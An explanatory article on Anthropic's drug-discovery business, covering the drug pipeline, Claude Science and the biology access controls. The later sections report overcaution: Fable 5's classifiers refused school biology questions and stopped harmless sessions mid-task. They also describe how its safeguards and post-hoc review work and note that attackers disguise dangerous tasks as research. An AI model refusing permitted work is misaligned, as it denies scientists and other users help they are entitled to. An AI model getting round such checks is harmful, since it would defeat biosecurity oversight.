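# Anthropic's drug discovery and life sciences business

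## The November 2026 news and how a drug is developed

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models. Seven former employees of its rival OpenAI founded it in 2021, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), and it became known for Claude's use in programming and office work. Since October 2025 it has also sold Claude to drugmakers and research laboratories for use in biology, and in June 2026 it announced that it would look for drugs of its own. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News in *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*.

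A day later, in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, Megan Cerullo wrote that the company now has to show investors it can keep growing and make money, and that it plans to do so by curing some of the worst diseases. She quoted from the prospectus (Form S-1), the document in which a company going public describes its business and risks to investors. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expects AI to "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quoted the whole sentence, which also lists diseases that AI might cure: cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases.

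That sentence is about medicine and doesn't mention money. It gives no date, and Anthropic qualified its claim about cures with "potentially". Chief executive Dario Amodei went further in a video for prospective investors that November, predicting the end of cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*.

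Experts told CBS News that Claude Science, the research workbench Anthropic launched in June 2026, could open "lucrative commercial opportunities". In Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026), Lloyd Price, a partner at a firm that advises on digital health mergers, saw the life sciences as a way for AI companies to spread their revenue across more kinds of customers and improve their public image. Anthropic's founders listed biology first among four areas of benefit in their letter to investors, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *全球最大规模IPO、10大药企9家买单，Anthropic刚刚上市* (2026). But Huxiu also noted that the company has not disclosed its health care revenue, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of a business this is.

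Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. It could therefore fund work on a disease even if a treatment would never be profitable. Whether cures could bring in money soon depends on how long drugs take to develop and how often they fail.

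### From target to approved drug

Most drugs work by attaching to one molecule in the body, usually a protein, and changing what it does. Researchers call that molecule the target. A small molecule is a compound of perhaps a few dozen atoms, such as aspirin, which chemists can synthesise and usually press into a pill. An antibody is a much larger, Y-shaped protein that tends to attach very selectively to its target. Manufacturers grow antibodies in living cells, and patients take them by injection or drip. A cell therapy is a dose of living cells. In CAR-T, the best-known kind, technicians take a patient's own immune cells, alter them to attack a cancer, and return them to the blood.

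Work on a new drug starts with a guess about what causes a disease, and so about whether making a particular protein less or more active would help patients. Occasionally scientists can learn the answer in advance from human genetics. In 2003 researchers studying French families with very high cholesterol traced the condition to overactive versions of a gene called PCSK9. Others then found people whose copies of the gene barely worked, and who had low cholesterol and little heart disease. This made blocking the protein unusually likely to help patients, but it still took twelve years from the French study until US regulators approved two antibodies that do it, in 2015.

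Most targets have weaker evidence behind them than that. According to The Decoder, Vas Narasimhan, an Anthropic board member who has run the drugmaker Novartis, thinks the biggest remaining challenge is knowing whether a target is biologically the right one for the disease.

Better guesses come from basic biology, the field in which two of Anthropic's early partners work. On February 2, 2026, the company announced partnerships with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of the largest private funders of biomedical research in the United States, and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2003 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Huynh, speaking for the Allen Institute, described a fairly narrow plan to Fortune (2026). The institute would use agents (AI models that plan and carry out a task in many steps, using software tools) for particular jobs, such as data analysis that can take months,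 rather than try to apply AI everywhere. Many computational biologists already used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Huynh also argued more broadly that laboratories now produce so much data, from the genes active in single cells to maps of the brain's wiring, that no single researcher can see all the connections in it. These were aims for the partnership, which had no results to report yet.

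Once a target is chosen, chemists look for a hit, which is any molecule that binds to it. They may test a library of a million compounds in the laboratory, or screen them by computer first. MedCity News (2026) used this step to explain Claude Science. In its example, a researcher requests a screen with one instruction, and the software runs the computing jobs and returns the results. A hit is nearly always a bad drug. It may bind weakly, bind to a dozen other proteins, or be broken down by the liver within minutes. Chemists make hundreds of variants to fix these faults, but fixing one often causes another. Antibody designers similarly must make the protein bind its target more tightly without making it clump or provoke the immune system. The molecule that is good enough to prepare for human trials is called the drug candidate.

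Researchers then run preclinical tests on computers, in cells and in animals. Toxicologists study which doses are harmful and which organs they damage, typically in two species, while other staff work out how to make the substance reliably and in quantity. In the United States, the company submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has thirty days to object before human testing can begin.

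Human trials run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients and look for the first real signs that it works. In phase 3, doctors typically assign several hundred to several thousand patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and follow them long enough to measure a difference.

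A drug candidate can act on its target as intended and still fail in phase 3. Merck's verubecestat, a pill for Alzheimer's disease, blocked an enzyme that helps make amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains. Amyloid levels in the spinal fluid fell steeply, but the patients still declined, and Merck abandoned the drug in 2018. Either the target was wrong or people were treated too late, and it took a phase 3 trial to show that the drug didn't help them.

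If phase 3 succeeds, the company sends its data to regulators. The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application and within six for a priority one, and it can require further studies after approval.

### What the stages cost and how many drugs survive them

No one study covers the whole route in detail, so the table below combines three. *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), by Paul and colleagues, mostly at the drugmaker Eli Lilly, provides the model for the stages before human trials. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) gives the lengths and success rates of the later stages, based on 9,704 drug programmes followed by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, and two partners. *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2016), by DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, gives the average trial costs, in 2013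 dollars. All three studies predate the current AI models, so they are a fair baseline, though today's prices are higher.

| Stage | Length | Cost per project | Share that goes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a hit | 1 year | $1 million | 80% |
| Turning the hit into a promising series | 1.5 years | $2.5 million | 75% |
| Improving it into a drug candidate | 2 years | $10 million | 85% |
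| Preclinical tests | 1 year | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $25 million | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | $59 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | $255 million | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | a US filing fee of over $4 million | 91% |

The lengths add up to 16 years. Paul and colleagues' total was 13.5 years, and Narasimhan's figure was 12, according to The Decoder. The trade group's durations include the time a drug spends waiting between trials, which probably explains part of the difference.

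The last four percentages multiply to just under 8%, which is also Narasimhan's figure for success. Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 52 go on to phase 2, 15 reach phase 3, 9 are submitted to a regulator and 8 are approved. Phase 2 has the highest failure rate because it is where a drug first has to help sick people. Companies attributed about half of the late failures reviewed in *Phase II and Phase III Failures: 2013–2015* (Harrison, 2016) to the drug not working well enough, and a quarter to safety.

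At the table's prices, trials for the same 100 drugs cost about $9.4 billion, or $1.2 billion for each of the 8 that succeed. A successful drug's own trials cost only about $340 million, so more than two thirds of the $1.2 billion pays for failures. Early-stage projects cost less individually, but a company has to run many of them for each drug it ends up selling. In Paul and colleagues' model, the early stages take about a third of the cash spent per approved drug.

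Estimates of the full cost of developing a drug vary widely. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated $2.6 billion per approved drug, of which nearly half is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) found a median of about $1 billion, based on public filings, which lean towards smaller companies. The most recent of these estimates, from the consultancy Deloitte's *Measuring the Return from Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), is an average of $2.2 billion for twenty large drugmakers in 2024. Narasimhan puts the big companies' spending on research and development at $150 billion to $200 billion a year, and the whole industry's output over 120 years at 800 to 1,000 drugs.

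All this makes it hard to turn well-designed molecules into revenue quickly. One skeptic told the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist that Anthropic has the money to discover many new drugs, but will then face the same problem as everyone else, which is how to make them succeed in trials. Developers still have to find the right dose, patients and combination with other drugs.

### Anthropic's move into biology

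Amodei had an answer to this before Anthropic sold anything to drug companies. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The essay argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of broad discoveries, such as gene editing with CRISPR, and that small groups of gifted researchers tend to make them. A vast supply of AI researchers, able to direct experiments as well as analyse data, could therefore make such discoveries perhaps ten times as often. Amodei also argued that much of the delay in trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, and that regulators can move fast when the effect is large, as they did with the Covid vaccines. The 5 to 10 years start only once AI this powerful exists, a condition people often omit when they repeat the claim.

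The essay appeared in October 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic began giving scientists free use of Claude through a programme called AI for Science, whose first projects were mostly in biology (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena*, 2026). Its first product for the field, Claude for Life Sciences, followed on October 20, 2025, and connected Claude to software that laboratories already used (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences*, 2025). Claude for Healthcare, for hospitals and insurers, came out in January 2026, and the partnerships with the Allen Institute and Howard Hughes followed on February 2. On June 30 Anthropic launched Claude Science and, at the same event, announced its own drug discovery programme for rare and neglected diseases. By then Amodei's prediction was often repeated in coverage of the company, as in Open Magazine's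 *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026). Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26. The next day it published *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), which describes its work with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and its own first drug programmes. Its shares began trading on November 19.

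## What Anthropic sells to drug companies

Anthropic sells drug companies the same Claude models it sells other customers, although it blocks some biology work on the strongest ones. Most of what it has built for drug companies since October 2025 connects those models to tools scientists already use, such as databases, analysis programs, computing clusters and, since August 2026, laboratory machines.

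### Connectors and skills

On its own, a language model can draw only on its training and what the user provides. Claude for Life Sciences added connectors, which let Claude read from or act in other programs. The first six for scientists included one for Benchling, where many biotech companies keep their laboratory notebooks. A scientist can ask what happened in an old experiment and get an answer with links to the original records. Another connector searches PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. A third lets biologists ask for analyses in ordinary language through 10x Genomics, whose instruments measure which genes are active in single cells. The other three connect to BioRender for scientific illustrations, Wiley's Scholar Gateway for journal articles, and Synapse.org for shared datasets.

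Connectors supply Claude with data. Skills are folders of instructions and scripts for handling that data, each covering one task. Claude follows the same instructions each time, so two scientists who ask for the same task should have it done by the same method.

Anthropic's first scientific skill cleans up single-cell data. In these experiments a machine should put each cell in its own droplet, but some droplets contain a dying cell, two cells or none. In a sample request in Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, the user tells Claude to discard any cell with fewer than 200 active genes (probably an empty droplet), more than 6,000 (probably two cells) or more than 15% mitochondrial content (probably a dying cell). Claude returns the filtered data, a report and a count of what it removed. This is routine for a specialist, so the skill probably helps biologists who can't program the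 most. Companies can also write skills for their own procedures.

Anthropic also sells Claude for paperwork, including trial plans and submissions to regulators. One sample document that Anthropic shows customers is a draft plan for a phase 2 trial of a Parkinson's drug. The trial would enrol 120 patients in three equal groups and is meant to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, on a scale where patients' results typically vary by 8 points. By the standard formula, that takes about 40 patients per group who finish the trial. But the draft also assumes 15% will drop out, which would leave 34 per group and cut the chance to about 73%. To allow for dropouts, the trial would need to enrol about 142 patients. Anthropic labels the draft as ready for review by biostatisticians, who would probably catch the error.

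### How Claude Science carries out an analysis

Claude Science is an app, not a new model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*. In the app, Claude does the analysis itself. It writes code, usually in Python or R, runs it in a sealed-off part of the user's computer, and uses the result to decide on the next step.

A chemist who wants to know which existing compounds might act on a newly chosen target can type the request in a sentence or two, and Claude drafts a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude then needs the chemist's approval before it opens a new folder, contacts a new outside server or sends a job to another machine.

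One agent coordinates the work and can start others to handle parts of it. For this request, one of those might look up the protein in UniProt, a catalogue of protein sequences and functions, while another fetches its three-dimensional structure from the Protein Data Bank. A third could search ChEMBL, which records how strongly known compounds affect known targets. Claude Science can query more than 60 databases, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). The databases also include ClinVar, which links genetic variants to diseases, and GEO, which stores gene activity data.

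Claude passes some calculations to models that other developers trained on molecules. Boltz-2 predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together and how tightly they bind. OpenFold3 also predicts molecular structures, and Evo 2 works with DNA sequences. All three are available through BioNeMo, a collection of biology software from the chipmaker Nvidia. Customers can call BioNeMo models on Nvidia's servers or run them on their own machines.

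Small jobs run on the chemist's laptop. For larger ones, Claude writes the job and submits it to the company's own computing cluster or to Modal, a firm that rents out processors and bills by the second. Before a Modal job starts, the chemist sees which machine Claude has requested and the longest time Modal could charge for, but Anthropic tells customers that there is no overall spending limit. By default, up to ten jobs can run at once for up to 12 hours each, and closing the app doesn't stop them.

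A separate reviewer agent compares Claude's claims with the record of the code that ran. It looks for wrong citations, numbers it can't trace and figures that don't match the code behind them. It doesn't repeat the analysis, and Anthropic warns that the reviewer reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. If Claude chose the wrong method and ran it correctly, the reviewer could easily miss the mistake.

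The chemist gets back tables, figures, structures that can be rotated on screen and, if requested, a draft report. Each file comes with the code and software environment that produced it, a plain description and the full conversation, so a colleague can rerun the work months later. The chemist can also copy the session at any point to try a second approach, or save the procedure as a skill to use on the next target.

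Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, has used the sub-agents to produce long scientific reviews. According to Anthropic, Lecoq wrote about 20 skills for the task. Some agents read thousands of papers and store the main claim and number from each in a database. Others write the sections from that database, each paired with a critic that checks accuracy and citations. A review used to take Lecoq's team up to two years, and Lecoq now has about ten, many over 100 pages. But the critics are also AI agents, and the team is still working with human experts to improve them.

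There is a little independent evidence of how far the app can work alone. In *Test Driving Claude Science*, Turner describes using it for two projects that didn't involve drugs, a literature review and an analysis of endangered species data that had waited for more than a year. The app worked for a couple of hours without help. It didn't get everything right the first time, but Turner considered it a large change in how to approach such work.

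### What leaves the customer's computers

Drug companies guard their data closely, because a competitor who learns a molecule's structure before the patent filing could do them serious harm. Anthropic designed the Claude Science desktop app to run on computers the customer controls, and the raw datasets and finished files stay there. But the Claude models run on Anthropic's servers, so every request sends them the conversation so far. According to Anthropic, that includes the contents of any file Claude has read, the output of its code and any image it has looked at. The structure of a secret compound would therefore be sent to Anthropic if Claude had to read it.

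Under its terms for company plans, Anthropic can't train models on this material unless the customer agrees, and the customer owns the results. Anthropic's staff may read stored conversations only for a specific reason, such as a security incident or an automatic safety flag. Cautious companies often ask that Anthropic keep no records, or that they be able to run the Claude models in their own cloud account, but Claude Science offers neither option. Anthropic also tells customers to keep protected health information out of Claude Science, because its health privacy agreement doesn't cover the app.

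These arrangements may soon change, because Anthropic is retiring the desktop app. By December 2, 2026, it had stopped offering the app for download and was moving Claude Science into Claude. Customers who chose the app because it kept their files on their own machines will have to check where the new version stores them.

### One chemical analysis from start to finish

When chemists make a compound, they have to check that it is the right molecule and pure enough to use. They usually do this with two instruments, but someone first has to convert the raw files into a readable form. Anthropic tested Claude Science on this task and published the result, along with a protein design campaign, in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). *Automated processing of raw NMR and LC-MS data with Claude Opus 5* (Kamber, 2026) gives the full account, following one routine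 sample from a contract research organisation, a laboratory that does such work for a fee. Kamber works for Anthropic and lists Claude Science as a co-author.

The first technique is nuclear magnetic resonance, or NMR, which helps chemists work out how a molecule's atoms are arranged. The operator puts the sample in a strong magnet and hits it with a pulse of radio waves. The hydrogen nuclei then give off faint radio signals at frequencies that depend slightly on the atoms around them. The instrument records them together as one fading signal, and software separates them into peaks. A peak's position suggests what kind of hydrogen produced it, and its area shows how many there are.

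Claude received the raw recording and a short prompt. After 23 minutes it returned a finished spectrum and a table of 18 signals. Four were broad, which suggested hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen. To check, Claude recommended a standard test in which a chemist adds heavy water. Its deuterium atoms replace such hydrogens, and their peaks disappear.

The laboratory had already run that test, so Kamber supplied the second file. Eighteen minutes later, Claude produced a figure and wrote in its headline that all four signals had gone. A built-in auditor then found that the headline contradicted Claude's table, and that the table relied on outdated rows. Claude recalculated and wrote, "Two regions clear, not four". A third signal was still there, and Claude couldn't compare the fourth because it overlapped with leftover water. The laboratory's measurements matched the corrected version.

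The second technique, LC-MS, combines liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry. A pump pushes the dissolved sample through a packed tube, and different substances come out at different times. A detector measures how much ultraviolet light each one absorbs, and a mass spectrometer then measures how heavy its molecules are. If one substance accounts for 96% of the absorption, chemists treat the sample as roughly 96% pure.

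This problem was harder because the file was in a manufacturer's proprietary format and Claude could find no program to read it. Claude worked out the layout itself, then checked its reading by adding up the ion signals in each of 2,664 scans and comparing the results with totals that the manufacturer's software had stored in the same file. The sums all matched exactly. Nineteen minutes after the prompt, Claude had found a molecular mass of 504 and a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

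That agreement in purity is mostly a coincidence. Claude calculated the main peak's share of three peaks, including one from the start of the run, before the laboratory began counting. The laboratory used seven peaks. Claude's data give 98.8% when counted the laboratory's way, because five small peaks barely showed up in Claude's version of the chart. Claude found only about a third of the impurity that the laboratory did, which could matter a lot in a drug. Kamber discloses this.

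Claude wasn't faster than a person. The laboratory's operator opened the NMR file 11 minutes after the instrument finished and spent 1 minute 49 seconds processing it. Claude took 23 minutes, but it also interpreted the spectrum and proposed the next experiment. The practical gain is that nobody has to attend to it while it works, and Kamber expects that Claude could process many samples at once. The test used a single sample, so it can't show how often Claude would get one wrong.

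### Plans, prices and help with installation

Claude Science has no price of its own. Anthropic includes it in every paid Claude plan, where it draws on the same usage allowance as the customer's other work with Claude. Zenken's *Claude Plan Comparison* lists these prices for April 2026:

| Plan | Monthly price | Buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro | $20 | One person |
| Max | $100 or $200 | One person with heavier use |
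| Team | $25 or $125 per seat | A group or company |
| Enterprise | By quotation | A larger organisation |

Anthropic has since added an Ultra plan, which also includes Claude Science. Drug companies and contract laboratories are meant to buy Team or Enterprise. At the April price, the more expensive Team seats for 100 scientists would cost $150,000 a year. Heavy users can pay more. On some Enterprise contracts, the customer pays for all its usage on top of the seats, and Modal bills separately for rented computers.

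Anthropic charges academic and nonprofit laboratories much less. It has opened 10,000 seats to them for one year. Standard seats are free, and larger ones cost $15 a month. It also offers up to $50,000 in credits per research project. Anthropic presents the programme as support for science, but it may also gain future customers, because many drug company scientists come from these laboratories.

On most Team and Enterprise plans, Claude Science stays off until an administrator turns it on. The administrator also decides which connectors, outside computers and websites staff can use, according to Anthropic's set-up instructions. A drug company usually has further work to do, such as linking Claude to its internal databases and meeting the rules for records that regulators may inspect. Anthropic provides specialists to help, and since October 2025 it has also worked with consultancies including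 Deloitte, Accenture, KPMG and PwC.

Drug companies do seem to want that help. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 78% of drug and medical technology leaders expected AI to play a central role in major change this year, while 14% had fully built it into daily work. Deloitte sells installation services, so it has a commercial interest in the gap between those figures. The guide recommends starting with a small pilot and measuring the results before a wider rollout.

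Much of what these customers buy isn't specific to science, and they can use it without involving Claude in drug research. Anthropic sells them Claude Code for software development, Cowork for routine office and data tasks, and versions of Claude inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

### From the computer to the laboratory bench

When Anthropic launched Claude Science in June, it began to describe Claude as able to run scientific work instead of only helping to plan it, R&D World reported. Anthropic compares this change to the one in programming, where AI began by completing lines of code and now does much larger jobs alone, according to MedCity News. Claude Science can run scientific work that is done on a computer, but a drug company also has to mix, heat and measure things, and Claude needs control of machines to do that.

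On August 27, 2026, Anthropic released an early version of the Model Hardware Standard, which Fortune (2026) called Anthropic's first move into physical AI. A laboratory may have a robot that dispenses liquids, an arm that moves sample plates and a reader that measures them, each made by a different manufacturer and running its own software. Specialists often spend weeks or months getting them to work together. Anthropic says the standard can cut this work to hours or minutes.

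It does this with a driver, a piece of software that translates between a computer and a machine. Every driver uses the same simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. Lab staff describe the machine in ordinary language, including details that don't appear in its code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this description to produce a reference file that lists what the machine can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent reads the file before it uses the machine. It can then direct several machines at once, watch the results and change settings during an experiment.

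For long or fast jobs, the agent can write a fixed program for the machines to follow. In one test, Claude nudged a laser, checked on a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the controls. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

Developers can use the standard with other companies' models as well as Claude. For now only selected laboratories and manufacturers have access, though Anthropic plans to make it open source. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to test a series of doses about three times as fast as before, with machines spread across three incompatible computers. At the University of Washington, an agent watched a DNA-copying reaction and stopped it at the right moment. The drugmaker Genentech automated a standard protein measurement as a trial. These examples come from short reports that Anthropic collected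 from its partners, and the procedures are fairly routine. Equipment makers including Tecan and Qiagen are adding or testing support.

Genentech's trial also showed why people still need to supervise Claude. Some protein samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude mistook for software bugs. Researchers had to explain that the problem was in the liquid and that changing the code wouldn't fix it. Anthropic says Claude makes such mistakes because it has learned about the physical world only from text and images. People also still have to operate any machine that lacks a programmable interface, because the standard can't connect to it.

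Users of Claude Science have to approve its access to data and computers, and Anthropic tells them to verify results before relying on them in research or publication. Anthropic prohibits using it to diagnose or treat patients. In October 2026, after several months of work with drug developers, Anthropic wrote that it had learned a lot about how Claude still needs to improve before AI can fulfil its potential in medicine.

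## Who may use Claude for sensitive biology

Drug companies can use Claude's full abilities in biology only if Anthropic approves them first. Anthropic offers its strongest model under two names. Claude Fable is open to any customer but blocks most professional drug research. Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer blocks, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. Other customers do their drug research on Opus, a less capable line. In September 2026 Anthropic began opening Mythos to more life scientists through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

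### Why Anthropic blocks work that drugmakers need

Drug researchers have to know how substances harm the body so they can avoid that harm, and virologists study how viruses infect cells so that others can stop them. Much of this knowledge could also help someone who wanted to hurt people, so specialists call such research dual-use. Anthropic gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom, in which scientists isolated the components that make a victim's blood pressure drop sharply.

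Anthropic can usually judge a user only by the text of a conversation, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker might write much the same thing. Anthropic says that skilled attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

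Anthropic says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities that person couldn't find anywhere else. Outsiders can't easily check this, because publishing the details would be dangerous. Anthropic probably takes the risk seriously, since it loses business by blocking biology, a field where it wants to grow, though an AI company also has a commercial reason to describe its models as powerful.

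### The CB-1 and CB-2 levels

Anthropic grades this risk under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. The policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model is at CB-1 if it could significantly help people make known kinds of weapons, and at CB-2 if it could help them make new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. According to Huxiu, Anthropic has rated its Opus models at CB-1 from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and no model had reached CB-2 by November 20.

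Anthropic described its tests for biological risk when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Specialists tried to get harmful help from Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic ran automated tests. It also held a tabletop exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* concludes that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but fell short of the next risk tier, so the company kept the same safeguards.

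These levels are too broad to determine who may use a model. Models improved rapidly for sixteen months while staying within CB-1. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are both below CB-2, but a company needs Anthropic's approval only for Mythos. If a later model reached CB-2, Anthropic would presumably restrict it further, which could make the next improvement in biology harder for drug companies to get.

### How the blocks worked before September 2026

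Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery when it released the model in June 2026. AI researchers objected after learning that questions about biological and chemical research went to an older Opus model instead, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

The Verge, an American technology site, tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, on school biology. The model refused to describe a cell membrane or explain what mitochondria do, what causes hay fever, or how asthma drugs work, according to IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on the test. Opus 4.8, which took over the refused questions, answered nearly all of them in full.

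Anthropic had done this on purpose, making biologists wait so that programmers and office workers could have Fable 5 sooner. It later wrote that the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards.

The blocks come from classifiers, smaller AI models that check users' requests and Fable's answers. When a classifier detects restricted biology, the system sends the request to Opus, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic trains the classifiers on written rules about what to allow, and adds a safety margin. Inside that margin, the classifiers block requests that are very likely harmless, because Anthropic would rather block some legitimate users than miss an attacker.

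Claude Fable 5's over-blocking of biology requests annoyed many people. It became a running joke, and some users said that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In early August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology.

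That did little to help drug companies. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology to Opus 5, along with requests about toxicology and molecular design, both of which drug developers need. Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connectors. One old entry in a company's laboratory notebook could therefore trigger a block even if the scientist's question was harmless. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger another block if it is still in the conversation. A company that calls Claude from its own software has to set up the fallback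 itself, or a blocked request just stops.

Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it refuses before Fable has written anything. It says the charge disrupts organised attacks on its safeguards, and justifies it by saying that biology is one of the areas where its classifiers made the fewest false alarms as of September 2026. But Anthropic intends to block drug design on Fable, so refusing a genuine drug designer isn't a false alarm by its definition, and a drug company can't use the low false-alarm rate to predict how often Fable will refuse its work.

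Drug research ran on Opus models. At launch, Claude Science used models including Opus 4.8, and scientists needed no special access, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* says that researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models on August 27. Opus also has safeguards and can refuse some requests, but any company could start using it without an application.

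### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. At first Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others, including some abroad. Foreign drugmakers had reason to be wary, because US export controls had interrupted access to Mythos 5 earlier that summer, and Anthropic restored it for a group of US organisations only after the government agreed. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invited life science researchers to apply for the newest version and didn't mention a US-only rule.

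The programme is for life sciences professionals. According to Anthropic, those it approves can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet (a smaller line of models) with safeguards that permit more biology. A company that is happy with Opus may therefore still want to join. Approval doesn't remove Anthropic's other safeguards, such as those against cyberattacks.

Huxiu describes two levels of access. Standard access covers everyday research, and Anthropic grants it to a team, which must renew it every year. Higher-risk access is for dual-use research and removes most of the life science blocks, but Anthropic grants it for one project at a time and only six months. Improving a hit into a drug candidate takes about two years, so a team that needed higher-risk access throughout would have to renew it three times and could lose it partway through.

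According to Huxiu, Anthropic keeps a record of these customers' use for 30 days and reviews it afterwards, instead of blocking requests as they arrive. If something looks wrong, Anthropic alerts an administrator at the customer's organisation rather than closing the account straight away. It doesn't train models on the records. Anthropic confirms that keeping records for 30 days is the default for Mythos models. Huxiu says the rule applies to the whole programme, which would include approved customers who use only Opus or Sonnet.

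Later review suits research better because a reviewer can compare weeks of requests with the work a team said it would do. One alarming question about a toxin may look ordinary in that context. But the reviewer sees a harmful answer only after the user has it, so safety depends much more on the initial vetting and on an administrator who will act on a warning about a colleague. Some of Anthropic's safeguards remain even at the higher level, but a dishonest employee at an approved company would face fewer of them than a member of the public would.

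### Secret compounds and stored data

For a drug company, the 30-day record may be harder to accept than the blocks. The stored conversations could contain a new drug's structure, the reason for choosing its target, and the experiments that failed. In early 2026, Anthropic's *발견에서 실제 적용까지*, a sales page for Korean customers, told drug companies that they could handle "proprietary compounds with confidence".

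Anthropic acknowledged in September that customers had complained about data retention. It developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, some in health care, to address those complaints. Prompts and answers stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's automated checks run there. If something needs human review, the customer's staff do it by default. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

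For now, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data, but Fable blocks drug design. Mythos 5.2 allows drug design for approved users, but the temporary exemption from data storage that Anthropic describes for it covers only certain cybersecurity customers. A drug company that wants to use the strongest model on a secret compound therefore has to let Anthropic store the conversations for 30 days. It could instead use Opus without having its conversations stored, but not in Claude Science.

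### Who gains from vetting

Huxiu argues that the restrictions help Anthropic sell. It says hospitals and drugmakers can't buy a system like this until they know what it can do, who may use it and how it will be audited, and that Anthropic has written this down. Regulators also get something they can check. This is plausible, because drug companies already work under rules about records and access, but Huxiu doesn't name a buyer that chose Anthropic for this reason. Eli Lilly extended Claude to its whole company in April 2026, five months before the programme opened, so at least one large drugmaker made a big commitment without it.

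Large companies will probably find it easier to join because they have lawyers and biosafety staff who can prepare an application for each sensitive project and renew it twice a year. A biotech company with fifteen employees may have to take a scientist off research to do that work. Academic laboratories can get free credits from Anthropic, which screens their projects for biosecurity, but as of July 2026 Anthropic didn't offer nonpublic models through the credit program.

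Approved users don't seem to pay extra for the model. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, while Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 in September. The burdens of approval are mostly paperwork, waiting and stored data.

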